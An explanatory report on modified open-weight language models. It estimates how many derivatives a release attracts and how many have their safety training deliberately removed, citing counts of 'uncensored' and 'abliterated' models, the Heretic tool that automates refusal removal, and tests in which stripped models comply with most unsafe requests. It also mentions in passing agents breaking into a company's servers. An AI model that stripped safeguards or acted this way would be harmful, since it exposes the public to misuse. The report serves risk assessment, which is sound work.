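# Fine-tuned and modified versions of open-weight AI models: who decides to remove safety training, and what the releaser answers for

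## What happens once a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published such models. Other people retrain, combine or compress them and publish the results online, usually without contacting the original developer. Some modified copies keep the safety behaviour the developer trained in, but others lack it, often because someone deliberately removed it.

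A language model passes text through layers of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. A model with "9B" in its name has about nine billion weights. Training software sets their values by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions. The finished model consists of a file of these numbers and a short description of how the layers fit together. Anyone who has both and a large enough computer can run it.

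The government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into several stages, including pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, to produce a base model. They then shape the base model for use in post-training. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

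Safety training is part of post-training. A base model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for help with a weapon. Developers therefore train it further on examples of acceptable answers, and reward the answers that human raters prefer, until it refuses harmful requests or gives careful partial answers. This training changes the same weights that store grammar and chemistry, so a releaser (the developer that first publishes a model's weights) has no separate safety file to lock before publication.

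### What the releaser gives up

Most people use language models as hosted services, where the model runs on a company's computers. The company can add safeguards such as input and output filters, logs and account checks. It can also give every user a corrected model at once, or shut the service down. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, revealed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

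The controls a developer has on its own hosted service don't apply to a downloaded copy of the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can run an open-weight model on a personal computer, on rented cloud machines or through a company that specialises in hosting models. By default the releaser sees none of this use, though it may be able to arrange some monitoring with a specialised host.

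Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". He is right about filters and account bans, but the claim seems too strong for safety training, which stays in the weights of every copy until somebody changes them. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, and are concerned about the few who are highly motivated.

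Publication is also irreversible. A website can delete the releaser's page, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. Bengio and colleagues still consider deleting the page a significant barrier to casual misuse. Limits on who may download the file are hard to enforce, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as an example. The releaser can publish a better version, but users of the old one have to choose to switch. The model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends in its *Model(s) Release Checklist* that releasers add a banner to the old model's page linking to the new version.

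A developer can also let customers modify a model without publishing its weights. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further for their own needs) but keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can still cut a customer off. But this control is imperfect. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used such a service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions.

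### Four ways to change a model

Anyone who changes a released model is a modifier, and the changed model is a derivative. Modifiers can use four main operations, which differ a good deal in what they require.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than its original training used. Williams and colleagues, drawing on work by Tom Davidson and others, estimate that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Nous Research, an AI lab in Texas, recently retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to reduce state-aligned censorship on subjects such as the 1989 killings in Beijing. By the lab's own evaluation, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. The retraining used about 52.8 million tokens (fragments of words), according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. That is about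 one part in 190,000 of a ten-trillion-token pre-training run, a round figure used here for illustration.

Hardware is often the larger obstacle. At the usual two bytes per weight, a nine-billion-weight model takes about 18 gigabytes of memory to run. Updating every weight commonly takes around 16 bytes per weight, or 144 gigabytes, because the training software also stores a correction and running averages for each one. For most individuals that means renting data-centre chips. Whoever modifies the model also needs the skill to choose good training examples and notice when the model has got worse at something else.

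Training an adapter takes much less memory than fine-tuning all the weights. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a block of weights *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Both methods use the same kind of training data, but a single good graphics card is often enough to train an adapter for a model of this size. The modifier can publish the adapter as a small file for others to attach to the original model.

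A merge needs no training data. The modifier takes two or more models with the same internal layout, nearly always descendants of one base model, and combines their weights arithmetically. In the simplest version, each new weight is λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b*, where *a* and *b* are the matching weights of the two parent models and the modifier picks λ between 0 and 1. A desktop computer with enough memory can do the calculation. Finding a good blend takes patience, because nobody can tell in advance whether a blend will have both parents' strengths or be worse than either.

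Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values but four bits only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available level and keeps some scaling factors to limit the rounding error. The nine-billion-weight model shrinks from 18 gigabytes to roughly 5, small enough for many laptops, but loses some accuracy. Ready-made tools can quantize a model, and some of them use a small sample of text to do it. Hugging Face suggests that releasers upload quantized versions themselves, for users with limited computing power.

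People run and modify open-weight models mostly for ordinary reasons. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Hospitals and banks may want to run a model on their own machines so that confidential records never leave the building. The original developer is unlikely to do this work for them because it lacks the capacity and, as Williams and colleagues observe, the knowledge of each sector.

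People can have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because guardrails on leading closed models had blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack. Nous Research would probably not describe what it removed from Qwen as safety. Cybernews quoted the lab as saying, "The values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away." The lab meant this as encouragement, but it applies equally to values that most people would want a model to keep.

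### How a derivative names its parent

Modifiers usually share their work through a hosting platform, a site where people can store, search for and download models. The best-known is Hugging Face, which keeps each model in a repository, a folder with its own page and history. Nvidia, the chip maker, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), counted more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, including modified versions. Antitrust officials in the US Justice Department have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels for distributing AI models, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Their concern is competition, but the platform's owner also decides which modified models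 stay available on it.

A repository can contain a model card, a text file that describes the model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field in that file, `base_model`, where the uploader names the model's parent, or all its parents if it is a merge. Unless the uploader has stated the relation, the platform infers it and labels it "finetune", "adapter", "merge" or "quantized". Visitors can then look up all the models that uploaders have declared as derived from a given model.

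All of this depends on the uploader. Hugging Face says in its developer course that model cards are not required for publishing. An uploader can leave the field for the original model empty, so the family tree that a releaser sees on the platform may be incomplete. It will not include derivatives that people keep private.

### One release, many decisions

Once a releaser has decided to publish a model's weights, each modifier decides alone whether and how to change the model, and needs no consent from the releaser or from any other modifier. Some releasers attach licence conditions on use, but Kapoor and colleagues judge these hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore.

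The same paper lists this dispersal of control among the benefits of open release. People with different needs can decide for themselves what behaviour is acceptable, whereas the developer of a closed model decides for everyone. That is a real advantage, but it also means that safety training survives in every public copy only if everyone who modifies the model leaves it in place. The outcome therefore depends on whoever is most willing to remove it, a problem that decision theorists call the unilateralist's curse.

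Someone who modifies a model makes three separate choices, and an assessor who treats them as one will misjudge the risk. The first is whether to modify the model at all. An assessor can infer little about safety from that choice alone, because modifications include quantizing a model to run on a cheap laptop and adapting one to translate a language with few speakers.

Anyone who modifies a published model also chooses whether to keep its safety training, and can make this choice without knowing it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened a model's safety training. Someone who merges two models, or quantizes another person's modified version, inherits whatever earlier modifiers decided.

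Someone who modifies a model then decides whether to republish it. On Hugging Face this is a separate step, in which the owner of a repository switches it to public. The owner can also gate it, which requires users to meet stated conditions before they download. If someone removes a model's refusals and keeps it on a home computer, the risk depends on how dangerous that person is. Once the model is public, the owner's intentions hardly matter, because anyone who can find the page can use it.

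Different parties make successive choices about an open-weight model. Suppose a company called Corvid publishes the weights of Alder, a nine-billion-parameter model with ordinary safety training. Corvid's management decides to do so after whatever testing it thinks is sufficient.

Siân, a developer at a Welsh hospital, fine-tunes Alder on anonymised clinical notes so that it can summarise them in Welsh. She intends to keep the safety training but does not check afterwards whether the refusals still work. Other hospitals ask for the model, so she publishes it as Alder-Clinic and names Alder as its parent model.

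Tom, a hobbyist, tries Alder-Clinic and finds that it refuses to answer questions about drug overdoses that he thinks any adult should be able to ask. He edits the weights to remove these refusals, and the edit removes the model's other refusals too. He could have kept the edited copy private, but he publishes it with the word "uncensored" in the name.

Ines, the last person in the chain, is a redistributor, which means she repackages other people's derivatives without making the underlying change. She quantizes dozens of models a month, including Tom's. She doesn't decide whether to keep the safety training, because the copy she received no longer has it. She decides only to compress the model and republish it. Her version is the one that runs on an ordinary laptop, and she leaves its parent field blank.

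Corvid made only one of these decisions and cannot reverse it. The final file has the medical knowledge Siân added but lacks the safety training Tom removed, a combination neither Corvid nor Siân chose. If the platform deletes Tom's repository, Ines's copy stays up until someone notices what it is, and nothing on its page shows that it came from Alder.

Sometimes one person takes every step. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, the YouTuber PewDiePie fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B into an assistant for home computers and removed its refusals with an automated tool. He planned to remove refusals from the next version too, and then quantize it. PewDiePie, rather than Alibaba, set the modified model's limits. He chose to draw the line at harm to oneself or other people, and on his lawyer's advice he described the model as not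 designed to give dangerous, actionable instructions, but Tom's Hardware found it unclear where the real limits lay.

Someone assessing a release can take these decisions in the order they arise. The first step is to estimate how many derivatives the model will have and how many of them will have their safety training removed. The assessor can then learn how removal works and calculate the chance that at least one modifier will do it. The next step is to test the model with the changes a hostile modifier could make, and to add whatever protection is available. After that, the assessor can check what the law requires and decide what the releaser should answer for.

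## Estimating how many derivatives a release will have

Nobody knows before a model is published how many people will modify it, but an assessor can make a rough estimate from earlier releases, because many modifiers publish their work on Hugging Face and name the parent model there. This is difficult because many uploaders don't name the parent, and a few models attract most of the modifiers.

### Family trees from declared parents

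In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each one to the parent models its uploader had declared. The resulting family trees vary greatly in size and shape.

The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 language model contains IBM's original and 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 of these derive directly from the original, five as fine-tunes and 13 as quantizations. The other 128 descend from two of the five fine-tunes. If IBM had counted only direct derivatives, it would have missed almost nine-tenths of the tree.

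The ten largest families in the data grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off. If a comparison model is young enough to still be in the steep phase, its current count of derivatives will be well below the final number, but assuming that the steep growth will continue will produce an overestimate.

A releaser who searched for derivatives by licence would miss some of them, even though some licences require every copy to carry the original terms. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in about 15% of them, usually because the child's was more permissive. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which restricts some uses. Uploaders who replaced it most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has those restrictions.

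The trees also depend on what counts as one release. Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of the same Alibaba model, as the roots of separate families. A company that publishes a model in three sizes therefore has to add up three trees to estimate its total number of derivatives.

### A count of the whole platform

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted every public model on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. Of the 1,817,398 models, 540,838 had a declared parent. These were 427,475 fine-tunes (including adapters), 100,564 quantizations and 12,799 merges.

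The average family had 29 models, but most were much smaller. Of the 25,184 families, 80% had five models or fewer, including the original, and only 117 had more than 1,000. Qwen1.5-0.5B alone had 32,497 direct derivatives. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) had earlier found the same imbalance, with 52 of 4,121 base models accounting for 80% of all fine-tunes.

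Chen and colleagues also took weekly snapshots from March to July 2025. In an average week, uploaders added 27,311 models and deleted 6,190. Derivatives made up 7,432 of the additions and 1,771 of the deletions, a net gain of about 5,700.

An assessor can use these rates to update the count. If they had continued, Hugging Face would have had about 3.02 million models by the end of July 2026. The platform's summer report put the total at 2.96 million, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Growth therefore seems to have stayed close to these rates. If derivatives kept their share of the growth, about 865,000 models had a declared parent by then.

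Extrapolating from older growth rates would have given an estimate that was far off. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found 74,970 models in October 2022 and a doubling time of 22 weeks. At that rate, the platform would have had about 40 million models by July 2026.

### Correcting for undeclared parents

All these counts miss derivatives whose uploaders named no parent. To find out how many, Chen and colleagues checked 378 models by hand against developers' websites and other documentation. Uploaders had declared a parent for 177 models, and 172 of those declarations were correct. Of the 201 models with no declared parent, 79 were derivatives. One was Google's own gemma-2b-it, so even major developers can omit the parent.

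The sample therefore contained 251 real derivatives. The declared links had a precision of 97% (172 of 177 were right) and a recall of 69% (they covered 172 of the 251). Multiplying the platform count by precision takes out the false links, and dividing by recall adds the missing ones:

540,838 × 0.97 / 0.69 ≈ 760,000

There were about 1.4 real derivatives for every declared one. With a sample this small, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 710,000 to 840,000.

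The sample is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues drew it from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models, which are not typical of the platform. Uploaders had declared a parent for 47% of the sampled models, but for only 30% of all models.

In the same sample, 39% of the models with no declared parent were derivatives. If that also held for the 1.28 million such models on the whole platform, about 500,000 would be derivatives. Adding the roughly 526,000 correct declarations gives just over a million derivatives in total.

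It is hard to say which result is closer. People who upload obscure models probably document them less carefully, which would push the true number up, but the platform also holds many models trained from scratch as exercises, which would push it down. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues collected had no model card, and so had nowhere to declare a parent. For the whole platform in mid-2025, a range of 700,000 to a million seems fair. For a single text model that attracts real use, the factor of 1.4 is a better guide, because its more popular derivatives will resemble the sample.

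Researchers are also trying to recover the missing links. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combines several metadata fields to do this. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that compares small samples of the models' weights, which can reveal a parent the uploader didn't list. Its designers worry more about false accusations than about missed derivatives, so a releaser who uses it should still expect to miss some.

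### What counts as a derivative

The estimate also depends on what counts as a derivative. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, March 2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. The wider count includes some derivatives that don't declare a parent model, but it can also include models only loosely connected to Qwen.

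Other counts from 2026 differ just as much:

| When | Who counted | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| January | Qwen team | over 180,000 |
| March | Hugging Face, derivatives | over 113,000 |
| March | Hugging Face, all models tagged Qwen | over 200,000 |
| August | Hugging Face, derivatives | 151,448 |
| August | Alibaba | over 300,000 |

The January figure comes from Inc. Russia, which cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Constellation Research quotes the August figure from Hugging Face's summer report, and Alibaba's claim appears in Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Alibaba may be counting tagged models, or including uploads to ModelScope, its own model-sharing site.

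Even Hugging Face's two narrower figures are slightly inconsistent. The summer report says people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, people would have added 24,000 to 29,000 models from mid-March to the end of July, but the count rose by about 38,000. Perhaps Hugging Face took the March figure from older data, or changed its method.

The declared count is best for comparing releases because an assessor can reproduce it for any model. The tagged count helps check how many derivatives the declared count might be missing.

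### Forecasting a single release

Once a model is out, its early growth gives some idea of what will follow. Bhandari and colleagues borrowed a formula that other researchers had developed to predict how many citations a scientific paper will collect. In their version, the number of fine-tunes *t* months after release is

*c*(*t*) = exp[*λ* Φ((ln *t* − *μ*) / *σ*)] − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter *μ* (immediacy) sets how soon the growth comes, *σ* (longevity) sets how spread out it is over time, and *λ* (relative fitness) sets the ceiling, exp(*λ*) − 1.

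For a made-up model with *μ* = 0, *σ* = 1 and *λ* = 6.91, the formula gives a ceiling of about 1,000 fine-tunes. It predicts about 31 after one month, 390 after three, 776 after six and 956 after a year.

The forecast is very sensitive to *λ* because *λ* is in the exponent. If the true value is 10% higher, the ceiling doubles to about 2,000. One month of data is not enough to estimate *λ* that precisely, since the curve has barely begun to rise.

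Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models reasonably well. For a minority, the fitting procedure returned implausible values, with *λ* as high as 100,000 or more, which would imply a final number of fine-tunes more than 43,000 digits long. The researchers attribute these failures to sudden jumps in popularity, which are what a releaser would most want warning of.

They also applied the method to downloads, projecting from 20 days of data that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would reach 1.3 billion within 75 days. The projection was almost certainly far too high, because the entire Qwen family, by then the most downloaded in the world, had reached only 700 million by January 2026, according to the Xinhua report in Inc. Russia.

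A more basic drawback is that the method needs data from after the release, so it can't help a releaser decide whether to publish the weights. The releaser has to base that decision on comparisons with earlier models. The method can still help with deciding how closely to monitor derivatives, or whether to expect trouble with the next version.

A releaser could reasonably treat the number of derivatives in the first six weeks as an early indication and count again after a year. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, but this average is a poor guide to the most popular models. Chen and colleagues found that the family of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024, grew from 10,919 models to 13,875 between March and July 2025. The Qwen1.5-0.5B family was more than twice as large but gained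 only 25 models in the same period.

### Where a count misleads

Some uploads come from scripts, which can publish a new copy at every stage of training or quantize each popular model on the day it appears. Chen and colleagues attribute the popularity of Qwen1.5-0.5B to its small size and versatility, but its 32,497 direct derivatives, followed by almost no growth, are equally consistent with a burst of automated uploads.

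Duplicates are also common. A redistributor may publish the same model at 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit precision, which can add three repositories to the count even though no one made a new decision about its safety training. Chen and colleagues list a merge with 65 declared parents whose quantized copy also has 65, probably because the uploader reused the model card.

Other errors make the count too low. A public count leaves out private copies, including those on company servers, and anything published on other platforms. Deleted models drop out of the next snapshot even if copies survive. Nobody has a good estimate of how many derivatives are missed, so even the corrected count can't be treated as an upper limit.

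The number of derivatives is also a poor guide to how many people use them. In its spring report, Hugging Face found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models, or 0.01%, received 49.6% of all downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, the summer report put the share with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads at 85.6%. New uploads cannot explain the increase, because the share would have risen only to about 60% even if nobody had downloaded any of the 530,000 models added this year. Hugging Face presumably changed what it was measuring.

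Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files. One person or automated process can therefore account for many downloads, and someone who downloads a model once can put it on a service with thousands of users. An assessor should probably report derivatives and downloads separately, since a rarely downloaded derivative may still matter if it reaches someone who would misuse it.

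### A worked estimate for Alder

Corvid, the imaginary company, can now estimate how many derivatives its nine-billion-weight model Alder will have. It needs to compare Alder with models of similar size and purpose and judge how popular Alder will be. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that more popular models tend to have more descendants. Corvid's reputation and publicity may therefore affect the number as much as the weights do.

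The studies above provide three cases. The last column multiplies the declared number by 1.4 to allow for undeclared parents.

| Interest in Alder | Comparison | Declared derivatives | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The smallest 80% of families | 1–4 | 1–6 |
| Moderate | IBM's Granite 3.1 | 146 | about 200 |
| High | Five most-adapted text models of 7–8 billion weights | 9,300–13,700 | 13,000–19,000 |

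These figures are only a starting point because the comparison models were of different ages when the researchers counted their derivatives. Corvid should look up current numbers for its own comparison models and note how long each has been available. The gap between the cases is still far larger than any correction for missing parents. If Corvid is a well-known developer and Alder is among the best models of its size, it is prudent to plan for the high case. If Corvid is a small company with no following, even the moderate case may be too high.

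Corvid should also split the total by type of modification. In the five large families, 48% to 78% of models were fine-tunes and most of the rest were quantizations. At those rates, the high case implies roughly 6,000 to 15,000 fine-tunes. The fine-tunes deserve the closest attention because fine-tuning is more likely than quantizing to change a model's safety training.

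## Estimating how many derivatives will have safety training removed

Most people who modify an open-weight model have no interest in its refusals, so an assessor also needs to estimate how many of a release's derivatives will be safety-removed models. These are models whose makers deliberately trained or edited out the refusals. The makers usually call them "uncensored", or "abliterated" if they edited out the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. Researchers have mostly found such models by searching for these words. Their totals range from about 6,000 to more than 12,000, largely because they counted different things.

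### Why the published counts differ

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched the names, tags and model cards of text-generating models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, and had found 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025. One term, "roleplay", probably inflated the total, because a model built for role-play may still refuse dangerous requests. The search also missed any model whose uploader didn't describe the change.

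Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find models that have few safeguards but whose model cards don't mention this. They mapped how 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets derived from one another, then trained a neural network to classify each model using its description and the models and datasets related to it. For example, if someone fine-tuned a model on a dataset of harmful answers, the network could detect that the model had few safeguards even if its card didn't mention it. The network flagged 11,598 models.

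Lin and colleagues present this as 11,598 out of more than 700,000 models on the platform. But the network examined only the 17,104, and most of those came from searches for words such as "uncensored", so the figures can't show what share of all models had safety training removed. The total also includes base models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had almost 20 million downloads. On models of known status, the network was right 98.9% of the time and keyword matching 74%. However, most of those models had descriptions that made their status clear, and the network may do worse on models whose descriptions don't.

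*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count, covering repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. It rejected 30% as false matches, which left 12,360. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

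Journalists have reported simpler counts. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those made in other ways. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) put the number tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" at more than 6,500 in July.

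| Source | Date of data | Method | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Neural network on a map of related models | Text models without safeguards, including base models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keyword search | Repositories of text models | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keyword search, then sorting by GPT-5 | Repositories, including 178 datasets | 12,360 |
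| NPR | May 2026 | Hugging Face's own listing | Abliterated models | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Uploaders' tags | Models with any of three tags | over 6,500 |

Counting by tag misses models whose uploaders didn't add a tag, which is probably why the July total is about half of 10a Labs' total.

The larger totals consist mainly of compressed copies. Lin and colleagues attribute 8,647 of their models to compression, and 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies. In Sokhansanj's data, at least 4,609 repositories contained files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Removing these and the 178 datasets lowers the totals to about 2,950 for Lin and colleagues and about 4,000 each for Sokhansanj and 10a Labs. The subtraction is rough because some people who remove a model's refusals publish only a compressed version. Even so, the three studies' counts of distinct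 models are much closer than their counts of repositories.

### Who removes the refusals and who copies the result

10a Labs divides its 12,360 repositories into 3,471 original safety-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. It calls the people who remove refusals "producers". In the Alder example, Tom is a producer and Ines is a redistributor. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producer accounts and 1,011 redistributor accounts, and only 24% of producers also redistributed models.

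Many people remove refusals, but few do it often. Of the producers, 61% had published only one safety-removed model, and the 22 busiest accounts made 31% of the originals. Production of compressed copies is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of them and the largest account alone making 36%. The owners of that account take public requests, in about 3,000 discussions so far, and have automated part of the work. A single user's request can therefore lead to a laptop-sized version of a safety-removed model, even if the model's producer does nothing.

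Redistributors made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, but the number varied widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9.

It is less clear whether redistributors seek out safety-removed models or simply compress whatever is popular. 10a Labs reports that safety-removed models make up 80% of the largest account's output and 6% of the third-largest's. But the third-largest account had published 364 safety-removed copies among more than 26,000 models, which is about 1.4%, not 6%. The reported percentages may cover only the repositories that 10a Labs collected. They are weak evidence of what the redistributors intended.

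### The effect of an automated tool

Until late 2025, a modifier needed some knowledge of a model's internals to edit out its refusals. Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automated the process. NPR reported that a user types two lines of instructions and the program may finish in only a few minutes.

10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original safety-removed models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. None of the originals published in October 2025 came from Heretic, but 132 of those published in November did, more than half of that month's total.

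Heretic probably caused much of this increase, but not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 or so came from other or unknown methods, and that is still well above the earlier average of 89 a month. Output from other methods therefore seems to have grown too, and some Heretic users would presumably have used another tool if Heretic had not existed. But 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were made, so Heretic's share could be higher than 10a Labs could detect.

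The program also changed who takes part. The number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. About half of Heretic's users published a second model, compared with 25% to 31% of those who used fine-tuning. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days.

An assessor should be wary of extrapolating from a recent trend. When Sokhansanj finished collecting data in September 2025, growth in the number of safety-removed models appeared to be slowing, and he suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable base models. Heretic appeared within about two months, and the number of new safety-removed models rose sharply.

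### From counts to an estimate for Alder

To use these counts for a new release, Corvid needs to know what share of a model's derivatives lose their safety training. Alibaba's Qwen family allows a rough estimate. 10a Labs traced 38% of the repositories it counted to Chinese models, and 80% of those to Qwen, or about 3,760 repositories. Hugging Face counted just over 113,000 declared Qwen derivatives in March 2026, which puts the share at roughly 3.3%.

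That figure is an average over more than two years, and the recent share appears to be higher. In early 2026, people uploaded between 879 and 1,077 models with safety training removed each month. If half came from Chinese models, as in recent quarters, and four-fifths of those from Qwen, about 390 a month were Qwen derivatives. Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives of all kinds a day, or roughly 5,900 a month, so the recent share would be closer to 7%.

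Both percentages could be too high or too low. 10a Labs included models whose uploaders declared no parent, while Hugging Face's count left them out, which makes the share look too large. Unlabelled safety-removed models make it look too small. Qwen may also attract more or fewer people who want to remove refusals than Alder would.

Applied to the declared derivatives in the earlier estimate, the percentages give these numbers for Alder:

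| Interest in Alder | Declared derivatives | Safety-removed at 3% | Safety-removed at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–4 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Moderate | 146 | 4 | 10 |
| High | 9,300–13,700 | 280–410 | 650–960 |

Corvid should count decisions to remove safety training separately from copies of the resulting models. Originals make up about 28% of the models in 10a Labs' data, so the high case implies roughly 80 to 270 separate removals. The rest would be copies and merges.

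The result for the low case is probably too reassuring. Using a percentage means assuming that each derivative has some small chance of having its safety training removed, but a person who runs Heretic on every new model will do so whether or not the model is popular. Alder's size may also draw attention. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion weights, close to Alder's nine billion, because models of this size run well on a good home graphics card.

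### What deleting a copy achieves

A releaser might hope the platform will delete versions of its model with safety training removed. After 10a Labs collected the data for its study, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. That account had published 936 compressed copies, or 11% of the study's total.

The disappearance did not affect the originals, which belonged to other accounts, or other redistributors' copies of the same models. 10a Labs states that the missing models persist as copies elsewhere, but it does not report searching for them. If only this account had compressed an original, people may have had to wait for someone to compress it again. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner took the models down.

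Lin and colleagues offer firmer evidence that copies spread. They searched five other model-sharing platforms for the names and owners of the models they had flagged on Hugging Face, and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 and Alibaba's ModelScope had 1,670. Some smaller platforms copy models from Hugging Face to attract users, so when Hugging Face deletes a model, these copies stay up unless the other platforms delete them too. The search would have missed renamed copies.

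A derivative may also be easier to obtain than the model it came from. Some releasers gate their models, but Sokhansanj points out that third parties that host modified versions don't necessarily do so.

10a Labs argues that redistributors are the bottleneck in the supply, because a few accounts make most of the copies. Action against those accounts would remove more files than action against the same number of producers. The effect might not last, though, because compressing a model takes little skill and new redistributors could take over. The largest accounts also compress ordinary models, so the people who rely on those would lose them too.

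The value of such action also depends on how many people use compressed (quantized) copies, and the evidence on this conflicts. In Sokhansanj's data, these copies made up 47.5% of repositories but received only 10.1% of downloads, which would make them much less important than 10a Labs supposes. But the 10.1% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj also reports that one account received 21.5% of all downloads, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest maker of compressed copies. The figure also leaves out downloads from other sources, such as Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own model library. Among the applications 10a Labs studied, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

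Safety-removed models get modest use compared with ordinary ones. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across his whole collection of safety-removed models, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from five accounts made up 60.6% of those downloads.

### Whether the models do what their labels claim

A label shows what the uploader intended, but the model may still refuse, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. He used DeepSeek's R1 model to draft the requests, then edited them to cover subjects such as fraud, disinformation, discrimination and breaches of EU or Chinese rules. He avoided the standard public test sets because people modifying the models might have used them in training. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300 its grades matched his own 99.7% of the time on whether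 the model had complied.

On average, the unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the modified ones with 80.0%. An earlier version of the paper gave 74.1% for the modified models, a figure that 10a Labs still cites. One of the unmodified models, a small version of DeepSeek R1, complied with 39%, which raised that group's average considerably. Larger modified models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

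Compliance rose most for harmful instructions such as writing a phishing script, from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests involving bias, perhaps because people who remove refusals care less about that subject. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the modification had not broken the models.

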